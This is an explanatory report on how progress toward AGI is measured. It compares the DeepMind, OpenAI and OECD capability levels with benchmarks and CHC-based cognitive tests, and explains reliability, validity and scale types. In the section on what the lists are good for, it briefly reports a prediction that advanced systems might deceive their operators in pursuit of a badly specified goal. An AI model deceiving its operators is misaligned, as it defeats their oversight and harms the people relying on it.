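# Measuring progress toward AGI: empirical tests and lists of capability levels

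## How a list of stages differs from a test

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI system that matches people across most mental tasks, though definitions differ. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. To describe progress toward AGI, some researchers and companies now publish lists of defined stages, while others build tests and publish AI systems' scores.

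The difference matters when someone claims that a system has reached AGI or a particular level, because readers need to know what would show that the claim is true. OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, as Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that "AGI has arrived". *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) pointed out that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. A claim of "level 3" would be no easier to check. Level 3 is "Expert" in *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) and "Agents" on OpenAI's own five-level list.

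### Three meanings of AGI

Part of the answer depends on what the speaker means by AGI. Legg means a machine that can do the cognitive things people can typically do, as he explained in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel similarly wrote of general intelligence comparable to humans' in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014).

OpenAI's 2018 charter sets a different standard for AGI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that only matched people at their jobs would not meet it.

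ARC Prize, which runs a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as a system that can learn every skill that people can, just as efficiently. This definition concerns how quickly a system learns, regardless of what it already knows.

A system could meet one of these definitions and fail another. A system that outperformed people in most jobs but needed millions of worked examples to learn each one would satisfy OpenAI's charter but not ARC Prize's definition. A system that learned as quickly as a person but hadn't yet been taught a trade would meet ARC Prize's definition but not the charter's. Whether either system would meet Legg's definition is unclear, because it doesn't answer two questions Morris and colleagues raise about it, "what tasks?" and "which people?". They also object to the charter's standard because some abilities, such as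 emotional intelligence, have no clear market price, and because law or custom might keep a system from doing valuable work it is able to do.

Experts can agree about every published test score and still disagree about whether a system is AGI. In interviews with George Musser for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they could already do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness declined to call today's systems AGI, because he said a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the whole internet first.

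### Belts and a stopwatch

The vocabulary for the rest of the problem comes mostly from psychology, and the example of a judo club is enough to explain it. Suppose the members wear coloured belts, from white to black, and run a timed three kilometres once a year.

The belts are a taxonomy, a scheme that sorts things into named kinds or grades by definition. A club might define a green belt as someone who can throw a resisting partner of equal weight in several different ways. An examiner awarding the belt still has to choose the throws and the partner, and decide how many failed attempts to allow. A capability taxonomy likewise sorts AI systems into kinds or levels of ability without testing any of them.

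A timed run is a test because everyone covers the same course and anyone with a stopwatch can check the result. AI researchers compare systems using an equivalent called a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

The coach presumably wants to know about endurance, which she cannot see directly, rather than about three kilometres as such. Psychologists call a hidden quality like this a construct. Reasoning and general intelligence are also constructs. The rule that turns a construct into something observable is its operationalisation. The coach's rule is to measure, to the nearest second, the time taken to cover three kilometres alone on a flat track in ordinary shoes. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) analyses GSM8K, a well-known AI benchmark, in the same way. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The tasks are word problems from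 primary-school mathematics, and an answer scores only if it matches the correct one exactly.

One of the two ways a test can go wrong is poor reliability, which means that repeating the measurement does not give the same result. A running test has poor reliability if a runner takes 13 minutes on Monday and 16 on Wednesday with no change in her fitness or the weather. Burnell and colleagues warn that an AI system can also produce very different results when it repeats the same task, especially one with many steps.

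The other fault is poor construct validity. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct it is named after. Suppose the club moves the run to soft sand. The times might now depend on body weight as much as on endurance, and in the same way every week. The run would be reliable but would still mislead the coach, and repeating it would not help her. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes reliability as a measure's agreement with itself under the same conditions, and validity as its agreement with what it is meant to measure.

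A coach could define endurance as the time taken to run three kilometres. This resembles operationalism, which *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes as the view that the procedure of measurement helps to fix what a quantity means. Realists hold that measurement estimates something that exists independently of it. The operationalist definition is consistent, but a coach who adopts it needs further evidence to predict from the times who will last through a long bout. Claims about AGI are nearly always about what a system could do outside the test, so the people who make them need a construct distinct from the test score. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) makes the related point that AI benchmarks differ from rulers and scales because they measure abstract constructs indirectly.

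Belts and times also differ as scales. Belts form an ordinal scale, which gives an order but no distances. A brown belt ranks above a green one, but the step from green to blue need not equal the step from brown to black. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences are equal, and this is true of seconds as well. The psychologist S. S. Stevens drew this distinction and derived from it a rule about which statistics suit each scale. Under that rule, set out in a table in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, the median suits ordinal data, while the mean needs an interval scale. *On Measurement Scales Neither Ordinal nor Interval* observes that psychologists, economists and medical researchers routinely average ordinal scores, and argues that the textbook prohibition is too blunt. Still, anyone who averages levels should give a reason to think the steps are comparable. Similarly, a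 system that climbs one level this year and another the next has not necessarily advanced at a steady pace.

Seconds on a stopwatch are equal amounts of time, but they need not represent equal amounts of endurance. A beginner may cut their time from 18 minutes to 17 in a few weeks, whereas getting from 10 to 9 can take years. Similarly, a rise in a benchmark score from 40 to 50 per cent and a rise from 85 to 95 per cent both mean ten more correct answers in every hundred, but whether they represent equal gains in reasoning depends on how hard those particular questions were.

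### Why each needs the other

Without a specified set of tasks, nobody can show that a taxonomy has put a system on the wrong level. The "Expert" level on the list by Morris and colleagues, for example, requires a system to perform at least as well as the 90th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. Suppose a company announces that its model qualifies, and a critic finds ten tasks where the model does badly. The company can reply that the definition only covers "most" tasks, and neither side can settle the dispute by counting because they have no agreed set of tasks to count over. The definition itself is not at fault, but on its own it gives nobody a way to find out whether the model meets it.

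Morris and colleagues propose no benchmark. They call their placement of example systems approximate and write that unambiguous classification will need a standardised set of tasks. They also decline to say what share of the tasks a system must pass, but they explain that a level can be ruled out by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot.

Legg would turn that into a procedure. He told Patel that he would want a broad suite of tests with human scores for comparison, followed by a deliberate search for anything people can typically do and the machine can't. If the searchers found nothing, he would conclude that "we're probably there". In a later version, which The Decoder reported in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, the searchers get months and access to every detail of the system. This is an improvement because the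 claim can now be disproved, but the verdict depends on how hard people looked. A week of fruitless searching is much weaker evidence than six months, and Legg accepts that an honest search could still miss a gap.

The opposite failure is a number that nobody can interpret. Patel opened the interview by pointing out that training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, falls from one model to the next, "but it's just a number". Some benchmark scores are almost as hard to interpret. According to *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026), their designers don't define what the benchmark is supposed to measure and treat the scores as if they needed no interpretation.

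In *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to a missing definition. Social scientists narrow a loose idea to an explicit definition, build an instrument to fit it, and only then take measurements. AI researchers often go straight from the loose idea to the instrument. In one of the paper's examples, people cite both the MATH and FrontierMath benchmarks as evidence of mathematical reasoning, but MATH's designers had problem-solving ability in mind, while FrontierMath's were thinking of what AI might contribute to mathematical research. If a model improved on only one of them, it would be unclear whether its mathematical reasoning had improved.

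Labeling a test does not define what it measures. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. One of the benchmarks, BBQ, is supposed to measure social bias. When scored by accuracy, its ranking of the models was closer to those of the reasoning benchmarks than to those of the other bias benchmarks. This does not prove that BBQ measures reasoning, but a developer who reports a good BBQ score as evidence of low bias needs to explain why the score supports that claim. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles introducing benchmarks. About a fifth gave no definition of what they measured, and nearly half of the definitions in the rest were contested.

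Astra's results show how much a stated purpose helps readers interpret scores that seem to conflict. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, the model scored 62.7 per cent with one set of supporting software and 99.9 per cent with another. ARC Prize explains that the lower score allows a fair comparison because it comes from a minimal setup used for every company's models, while the higher score shows what Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI designed for it. ARC Prize also declined to call the model AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike the real world. The computer scientist Toby Walsh made a similar point to Information Age, in *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*, saying that the test covers a very specific part of AGI and that there will probably never be a single test for the whole.

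Wallach and colleagues distinguish conceptual debates, about what a word should mean, from operational debates, about whether a procedure captures a meaning already chosen. Bach and Agüera y Arcas are having a conceptual debate, which more test results will not settle. The debate over whether 62.7 or 99.9 per cent is the better guide to Astra's ability to learn is operational, so a better definition alone will not resolve it.

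A list of levels is supposed to describe partial progress toward AGI, which Goertzel correctly predicted in 2014 would be controversial to measure. He expected less controversy over human-level AGI, which he thought might be relatively straightforward to recognise, for instance with the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. That optimism has not held up. Morris and colleagues note that language models already pass some versions of the Turing test, and they conclude that passing is not enough to show AGI.

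### The order of the work

Anyone who builds a measure of progress toward AGI, or checks a claim based on one, has roughly the same decisions to make. They are listed below in their natural order, although people often revise an earlier decision because of practical limits at a later step.

1. Define the target: which sense of AGI, or which level on which list.
2. Choose tasks that stand for it. They might come from a map of human mental abilities, from problems that demand new learning, or from real work.
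3. Run the test on the system and on a described group of people, under fixed conditions, and more than once.
4. Turn the results into a score or a level.
5. Check that the score reflects the construct.
6. Rule on the claim, whether it is that AGI has arrived or that a forecast has come true.
7. Decide whether the work counts as science, which depends among other things on whether other people could repeat it and whether the result could have gone against the claim.

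## Defining the target: the published lists of capability levels

Several existing lists of levels can be used to describe partial progress toward AGI. Researchers at Google DeepMind published one in November 2023, and OpenAI showed its own to employees in July 2024. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy countries, released a set of scales in June 2025. All of them end at level 5, but the same level number means different things on different lists, and placing a system at a level takes different kinds of evidence.

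### Google DeepMind's grid

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine existing definitions of AGI for ideas worth keeping. Two of the definitions came with tests. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had proposed five tasks, including understanding a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had proposed giving a system $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. Morris and colleagues thought that failing some of Marcus's tasks might rule a system out as AGI, but doubted that passing all five would be enough to qualify it. They found Suleyman's target too narrow and worried about what a system might do if profit were its only goal.

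They drew six principles from the comparison:

1. Judge a system by what it can do, not by how it does it. An AGI need not think like a person or be conscious.
2. Count both generality, the range of tasks a system can handle, and performance, how well it handles them. A system that attempts everything but often gets it wrong does not qualify.
3. Require mental tasks but not physical ones. The mental tasks include metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. A robot body would make a system more general, but AGI does not need one.
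4. Look at potential, not deployment. A demonstration is enough, even if law or caution keeps the system out of use.
5. Choose tasks that people value in real life, a quality known as ecological validity, even when they are harder to score automatically.
6. Describe the whole path to AGI, not a single finish line.

The result is a grid whose rows are levels of performance. The columns separate narrow systems, which do one clearly defined task or set of tasks, from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills. The examples below show where Morris and colleagues placed systems in 2023.

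| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
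| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | None yet; this would be artificial superintelligence |

A general system earns a level by reaching it on most tasks. In 2023 ChatGPT and its rivals were already Competent at short essays and simple programming, but Morris and colleagues judged them only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right. That put them at level 1 overall.

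The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question. A system's written English, for instance, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in the language. This makes level 2 harder to reach than its name suggests. A Competent AGI would have to match the median translator, the median programmer and the median bookkeeper all at once, which probably no human could do, since most people are good at only one or two trades.

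The comparison group is easy to overlook, as one of the 2023 placements shows. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw. But Expert level requires performance at the 90th percentile of people skilled at the task, and most people are not skilled at drawing. DALL-E 2 sometimes drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, so it might have ranked much lower against working illustrators.

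The same example shows a tension between two of the principles. Morris and colleagues thought that many users would get only Competent results from DALL-E 2 because writing good prompts was difficult. The system is still Expert if rated on its potential, but Competent if rated on its performance in actual use, which they also want benchmarks to reflect. They do not settle which should decide the level.

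The paper has a separate scale for autonomy, which is how much freedom people give a system. At level 0, people do everything themselves. At level 1, the AI is a tool, such as a grammar checker, for routine parts of a job. At level 2, it is a consultant that does substantial work when asked, and at level 3, it is a collaborator on equal terms. At level 4, "expert", the AI leads and a person gives guidance. At level 5, it is an agent that acts on its own.

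Morris and colleagues expect more autonomy to become practical as systems become more capable. They think an Emerging AGI is probably good enough to be a consultant, while a full agent probably requires at least a Virtuoso AGI. But people can give a system less autonomy than it could handle. For example, even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, a driving examiner will still need a car that the candidate has to drive. Anyone checking a claim also needs to know which scale it refers to, since "expert" is level 3 for performance and level 4 for autonomy.

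### Twenty tasks and three ratings

The percentiles define performance fairly precisely, at least on paper, but the definition of generality is much looser. Morris and colleagues leave open what share of tasks a system must master, which tasks should count, and whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. They propose no benchmark because the work is too complex and needs people from many organisations and disciplines. They would like a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks, since nobody can list everything a general system might be able to do.

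Much depends on the missing share. Suppose testers have agreed on 20 tasks, and a system reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults on 12 of them, the 60th on 5 and the 30th on 3.

| Meaning of "most tasks" | Tasks needed | Tasks at the 90th percentile or higher | Tasks at the 50th percentile or higher | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 10 | 12 (enough) | 17 (enough) | Expert |
| 80 per cent | 16 | 12 (too few) | 17 (enough) | Competent |
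| 90 per cent | 18 | 12 (too few) | 17 (too few) | Emerging |

The system is the same in every row. If the testers sort its 20 results from best to worst, the rating depends only on the tenth result if the threshold is half the tasks, the sixteenth if it is 80 per cent, and the eighteenth if it is 90 per cent.

"Levels of AGI" gives some support to each of these readings. It refers to "most" tasks, and in one place to "the majority" of a future benchmark, which suggests that a little over half would be enough. But the same passage says the share will likely be very high, though probably not 100 per cent, and gives 90 per cent as an example of a possible rule. A company could therefore cite the paper to call this system an Expert AGI, while a critic could cite it to call the system Emerging.

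Even with a fixed share, the result would depend on how the testers divide up the tasks. Suppose they split each of the system's three weakest tasks into three. The system would then reach the 90th percentile on 12 of 26 tasks, or 46 per cent, and drop from Expert to Competent under the most lenient rule, even though its performance had not changed. A compulsory task could have an even larger effect. If learning a new skill were compulsory and the system reached only the 30th percentile on it, the system would be Emerging whatever the required share.

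So a company that claims a level on this grid should publish its list of tasks, the share of those tasks it required, and any it treated as compulsory.

### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI's list became public through the press. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward ‘human-level’ problem solving*, executives and other senior leaders put the levels together and presented them at an all-hands meeting. The company considered them a work in progress and planned to collect comments from employees, investors and its board.

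Bloomberg also reproduced an OpenAI document with short definitions of the levels, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) repeated those definitions. Bloomberg's own descriptions are somewhat more detailed and in places set a different standard.

| Level | Definition in the document | Bloomberg's description |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Chatbots | Converses in ordinary language | The kind of AI available in 2024 |
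| 2: Reasoners | Solves problems at a human level | Solves basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3: Agents | Can take actions | Can spend several days taking actions for a user |
| 4: Innovators | Can aid in invention | Can come up with new innovations |
| 5: Organisations | Can do the work of an organisation | The same |

A program that books a meeting room takes actions, so it would meet the short definition of level 3, but it would not meet the longer one. At level 4, a system that searches old patents for an engineer aids in invention without inventing anything. Whether a system has reached level 3 or level 4 therefore depends on which wording is used, and even the longer wordings are incomplete. Bloomberg's description of level 3, for example, omits how difficult the work should be and how often the agent may fail.

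At the July meeting, executives told employees that OpenAI was at level 1 and close to level 2. In September 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the reasoning abilities of a new model, o1, were taking the company to the beginning of level 2. Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024) reported the remark, along with his prediction that level 3 would follow "relatively quickly".

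Altman saw the levels as an improvement on asking whether a system was AGI or not. He told an audience in November 2024 that the yes-or-no question had become "too coarse", CNBC (2025) reported. In a January 2025 interview with Bloomberg, quoted in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, he said he hoped the levels would give "more specific grounding" to discussions of progress. He also said that the organisers of the ARC-AGI challenge had set a pass mark of 85 per cent and that a new OpenAI model had scored 87.5. Other people can check that claim against a number, but they could not check his placement of o1 in the same way because the five levels have no pass marks.

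The list also doesn't show where AGI begins. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, pointed out that the term appears nowhere on it, and wondered whether AGI would arrive at level 4, level 5 or some future level 6. Altman conceded in the January interview that "you can find people that would call each of those AGI". If AGI means matching a person, level 5 seems too late, because no single person can do the work of a whole organisation. The answer also had commercial consequences. Goldman noted that, under OpenAI's structure in 2024, the board decided when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence did not cover any system that had reached it.

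In August 2025 Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term" because companies and people defined it differently. He had also said that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5, did not meet his personal definition because it could not keep learning by itself. None of the five definitions includes continuous learning, so a system could presumably reach the highest level and still not be AGI in Altman's sense. OpenAI's leaders also still ask whether a model is AGI. Greg Brockman's verdict on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 addressed that question, not the model's level.

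### The comparison with self-driving cars

Morris and colleagues modeled their levels of AGI on the levels of driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering society. That scale runs from level 0, a car with no automation, to level 5, a car that drives itself everywhere. Morris and colleagues credit it with allowing clear discussion of policy and progress, and hoped levels of AGI would do the same. Bloomberg noticed that DeepMind's list resembled the driving scale, and Axios noticed the same about OpenAI's.

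The comparison is less close than it looks, because the driving levels mostly describe how a person and a car divide the work of steering, watching the road and taking over when something goes wrong, not how well the car drives. They resemble DeepMind's scale of autonomy more than its scale of performance. Morris and colleagues estimate that a car at level 5 on the driving scale would probably be a Virtuoso or Superhuman AI on their own grid, but narrow rather than general.

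Driving is also a single job, so regulators can disagree about how safe a self-driving car should be without first having to decide what share of all human activities it must master. Choosing that share causes most of the difficulty in the 20-task example, and the driving scale doesn't show how to do it.

### The OECD's nine scales

Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, told CNBC that AI firms should have to declare how their products measure up to "globally agreed metrics". The OECD hopes to supply metrics of this kind. Its AI Capability Indicators, still in a trial version, are nine scales covering language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and learning, vision, object manipulation, and robotic intelligence. More than 50 experts worked on them over five years.

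On each scale, level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 means reproducing every aspect of the human ability. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* objects that DeepMind's standard of outperforming 100 per cent of humans is abstract and difficult to measure. The OECD defines its own levels with descriptions instead of percentiles, and links each rating to formal tests where these exist, and otherwise to competitions or studies of individual systems. Expert judgement fills the gaps in this evidence, which are large for creativity and social interaction, and at the upper levels of most scales, where experts sometimes had no solid measurements.

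The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates AI at level 3 for language, creativity, vision, and knowledge and learning, and at level 2 for everything else. These ratings describe the best systems of November 2024, so they are also out of date. The OECD planned the first update for early 2026.

To be assigned a level, a system must "consistently and reliably possess most aspects" of the capability described, but the OECD does not say how many aspects make "most". The description of level 3 includes advanced logical reasoning. The experts found that language models could not reason analytically in a well-formed way, made up false information and could not learn as they went along, but still gave them a 3 because they had most of the other qualities on the list. The chapter on method has a stricter rule, under which AI at a given level can simulate all aspects of the capability up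 to that level, so a reader who relied on that chapter would expect more from a level 3 system than the experts found.

OpenAI's and the OECD's lists can be compared directly on problem solving. Altman had put o1 at the beginning of OpenAI's level 2, which is human-level problem solving. A few weeks later, the OECD's experts considered a preview version of the same model. They thought that language models, still including o1, met some of the requirements for level 3 on the OECD's problem-solving scale but were too brittle to deserve it. That left o1 at level 2 on both lists, but the OECD's level 2 is three levels below human equivalence.

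The OECD's experts wrote the lower levels to describe what AI had already achieved and the upper levels to describe what remained, so it is unsurprising that every rating is near the middle, at 2 or 3, as the OECD more or less acknowledges. The clustering would be surprising only if the experts had first defined the levels another way, such as by the abilities of children at different ages, and then found AI in the middle of all nine scales.

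The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. This would be harder to reach than DeepMind's target in one way, since two of the scales require a robot's physical skills, which Morris and colleagues explicitly leave out. But it could be too easy in another, because each rating describes the best AI in that field rather than one particular system. The 3 for creativity, for example, was based on AlphaZero, a game-playing program, while language models were typically at level 2. Under the same rule, nine specialist systems could meet the benchmark by each reaching level 5 on a different scale, even though none of them was general. The benchmark should require a single system to reach level 5 on all nine.

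### What the lists are good for

The best argument for DeepMind's grid is that it gives people who define AGI differently a common vocabulary. Morris and colleagues place several rival definitions on it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models of the time were already AGI, and their definition fits at Emerging. Shane Legg's definition fits best at Competent, and the one in OpenAI's charter fits best at Virtuoso. Two people who disagree about whether a system is AGI might therefore agree on its level and realize that they only define the term differently.

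ARC Prize's definition fits the grid less well because it depends on how efficiently a system learns. A level on the grid would not measure that efficiency, since a slow learner could still reach a high percentile on most tasks after training.

Another argument for levels is that they let governments prepare for particular risks instead of waiting for one dramatic moment. Morris and colleagues expect Expert AGI to displace workers on a large scale, but also to make fewer obvious mistakes than weaker systems. They associate Virtuoso AGI and superintelligence with the most extreme dangers, such as a system that deceives its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal. These are predictions, and they depend on abilities improving roughly together. A system that was superhuman at chemistry and mediocre at everything else would have a low overall level but might still be very dangerous. Morris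 and colleagues also warn that a system might acquire a strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning.

Levels have also proved usable in policy research. OECD (2026) compared the nine ratings with the abilities that different occupations require, and calculated how far AI falls short of each. The gap was smallest for routine information processing and administrative work, and largest for jobs that involve complex decisions, responsibility and an understanding of other people. A list of benchmark scores would have been much harder to match with occupations. However, any index that adds up gaps between levels assumes that a step on the language scale is comparable to a step on the vision scale, and ordinal scales don't justify that assumption.

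Critics reply that a list of levels may only replace one vague term with others. Axios, for example, suggested that human-level problem solving could be as hard to specify as AGI. This criticism fits OpenAI's list as the press reported it. It only partly fits DeepMind's, which has definite percentiles but is vague about which tasks to test and how many. The OECD's descriptions fall in between. They are less precise than percentiles, but experts have used them to rate systems and have given reasons that others can dispute.

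Numbered levels have also been criticized for implying that abilities arrive in a fixed order. DeepMind's performance levels must come in order, because a system at the 90th percentile has also passed the 50th. OpenAI's levels describe different kinds of ability, so their order is a prediction. AlphaFold had already helped scientists work out the structures of proteins, which sounds like aiding in invention (level 4), although it could not hold a conversation (level 1). OpenAI might answer that its list is only for general systems, but even a general system could contribute to an invention before it can work alone for several days.

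The OECD had the same difficulty with hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. On its knowledge scale, hallucination disappears at level 5. The language scale also puts the critical thinking that would help prevent it at level 5, but the metacognition scale puts the ability to critically evaluate one's own knowledge at level 3. The OECD attributes the mismatch to disagreement among its experts about how hard hallucination is to fix, and says it may need to make the scales consistent.

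Uneven ability is a more basic problem for any scheme that gives a system one overall level. Nick Patience, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told CNBC that it is more useful to talk about specific capabilities than about "general" intelligence. The OECD partly does this by keeping its nine ratings separate. Morris and colleagues keep the single level, but recommend that developers also publish the mixture of levels behind it. The mixture can matter more than the overall level. In the 20-task example, two systems could have the same number of tasks at each level and both be rated Competent under the 80 per cent rule, even though one is weak at three tasks involving numbers and the other at three involving languages. The rating would not help a translation agency choose between them.

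## Choosing tasks from a map of human mental abilities

The translation agency could choose between those two systems if the testers sorted the 20 tasks by the ability each requires and published a separate result for each ability. These results, compared with human scores, form a cognitive profile. To build one, testers need a list of human mental abilities and a way to test each. Psychologists have worked on such lists for more than a century, and two groups of AI researchers have used that work to plan tests for AGI.

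### A test based on intelligence research

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the theory, co-wrote the paper.

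CHC theory comes mainly from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of test scores that rise and fall together. Suppose psychologists give a thousand people tests of vocabulary, general facts, mental rotation and mazes. If people with large vocabularies also tend to know a lot of facts, but are only slightly better than average at rotation and mazes, the psychologists infer that one ability affects scores on the two verbal tests and another affects scores on the two spatial ones. Carroll surveyed many such studies in 1993. CHC theory, which grew out of this work, has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning below it, and many narrow abilities such as induction below those.

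Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. They note that since the late 1990s, publishers have used CHC to revise almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals. The paper also refers readers to two 2019 articles that criticise the theory. Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten domains from CHC's broad abilities and give each domain 10 per cent of the total score.

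| Domain | Example of a task |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what is likely to happen if a glass bottle falls on concrete |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a document of several pages |
| Mathematics | Work out the chance that an airline has overbooked a flight |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Discover an unstated rule for sorting cards |
| Working memory | Reverse a short list after adding a number to it |
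| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a draft novel read yesterday |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds |

The paper uses a mixture of human tests and AI benchmarks, though it describes its method as giving AI systems the tests that psychologists give to people. For full points in science, a model needs top marks in two subjects out of physics, chemistry and biology in the American Advanced Placement exams, which secondary-school students take for university credit. Two subjects are enough because the aim is to check for a reasonable knowledge of science, not mastery of every branch. For arithmetic, a model needs more than 95 per cent on the GSM8K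 benchmark. Many of these pass marks count only if the tester also checks that the model has not memorised the answers, for instance by rewording the questions.

On-the-spot reasoning covers problems that people cannot solve from habit. In one deduction question, Mark either went to the gym last night or visited his teacher. He would visit his teacher only by appointment, and he had no appointment. If he drove, he did not go to the gym. So Mark went to the gym and did not drive. Another question is whether a shopper carrying a can of mouldy crisps to the till is likely to know about the mould.

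Hendrycks and colleagues test induction with Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people work out the pattern in a grid of shapes and choose the missing piece. They have two private sets of these puzzles, each in a visual version and a version that describes the shapes in words. In each version, a model earns no points if it scores below the human median, 1 point from the median up to the 90th percentile, and 2 points at the 90th percentile or above.

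Some working memory tasks are very easy for people, such as putting a few nonsense words in alphabetical order. Others require sound or video. A model might have to repeat a sentence in a deeper voice and turn it into a question, or watch *Star Wars* and report what Ben Kenobi says about Darth Vader's midichlorian count. The correct answer is that the film doesn't discuss it. In the hardest task, dual n-back, the model follows a stream of images and a stream of sounds at the same time and reports whenever the current item in either stream matches the one two steps earlier.

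Hendrycks and colleagues treat all these items as examples of a task rather than a fixed set of questions. Testers can therefore replace an old dataset with a better one, which helps the method stay useful as models improve. The researchers acknowledge that this flexibility also means two testers may give the same model different scores.

GPT-4 scored 27 per cent overall and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, but their profiles of scores on each ability are more informative. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. It also earned nothing for adaptation, the card-sorting ability, which the paper relates to the ARC-AGI-3 games. GPT-6 Astra has since done very well on those games, so the profile is probably out of date on adaptation. The project's website gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

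### Objections to the domains and their weights

Giving every domain the same weight still favours some abilities over others. In people, fluid reasoning strongly predicts performance on other mental tests, which might be a reason to give it more weight. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that this correlation may not hold for AI systems, and that equal weights reflect their agnosticism about which abilities matter most. This is a good answer to the case for giving reasoning extra weight, but the score also depends on how the paper divides up the domains, as in the 20-task example. Memory counts for 30 per cent of the score because the paper divides it into working memory, storage and retrieval. As one of eight equal domains, it would count for 12.5 per cent. Planning is worth 1 per cent, half as much as rhythm and musical judgement together. The paper accepts that other weights could be reasonable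 and recommends publishing the whole profile along with the total.

A second difficulty is that the test penalises people who lack a sense. A blind professor would lose about 16 points: 10 for visual processing, 4 for visual working memory and 2 for the visual version of the induction puzzles. Few people would conclude that she was 16 per cent short of general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and physical skill because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors, but a critic could use the same argument against including sight and hearing. Hendrycks and colleagues might answer that interpreting a picture is mental work even if detecting light is not. That seems right, but it only justifies testing vision, not requiring it for a perfect score. Burnell and colleagues say in their framework that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

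Burnell and colleagues also object that existing proposals, including this one, do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede the point about breadth, writing that their list is not exhaustive and that their examples are specific to English. They defend the absence of a separate social domain by pointing out that social skills appear in several places, such as recognising emotions in faces under visual processing. The objection about human comparisons is harder to answer. Some of the pass marks come from human results, but others, such as 95 per cent on GSM8K, are simply high scores, so the pass marks do not show how a typical well-educated adult would do on the whole test.

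### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

The framework that Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2026 is meant to fill both gaps. It draws on test scores, experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. The wider evidence matters because factor analysis finds abilities from differences between people. Nearly every healthy adult can remember what they did yesterday, so a test of that ability would hardly distinguish one adult from another, though it might distinguish all of them from a machine.

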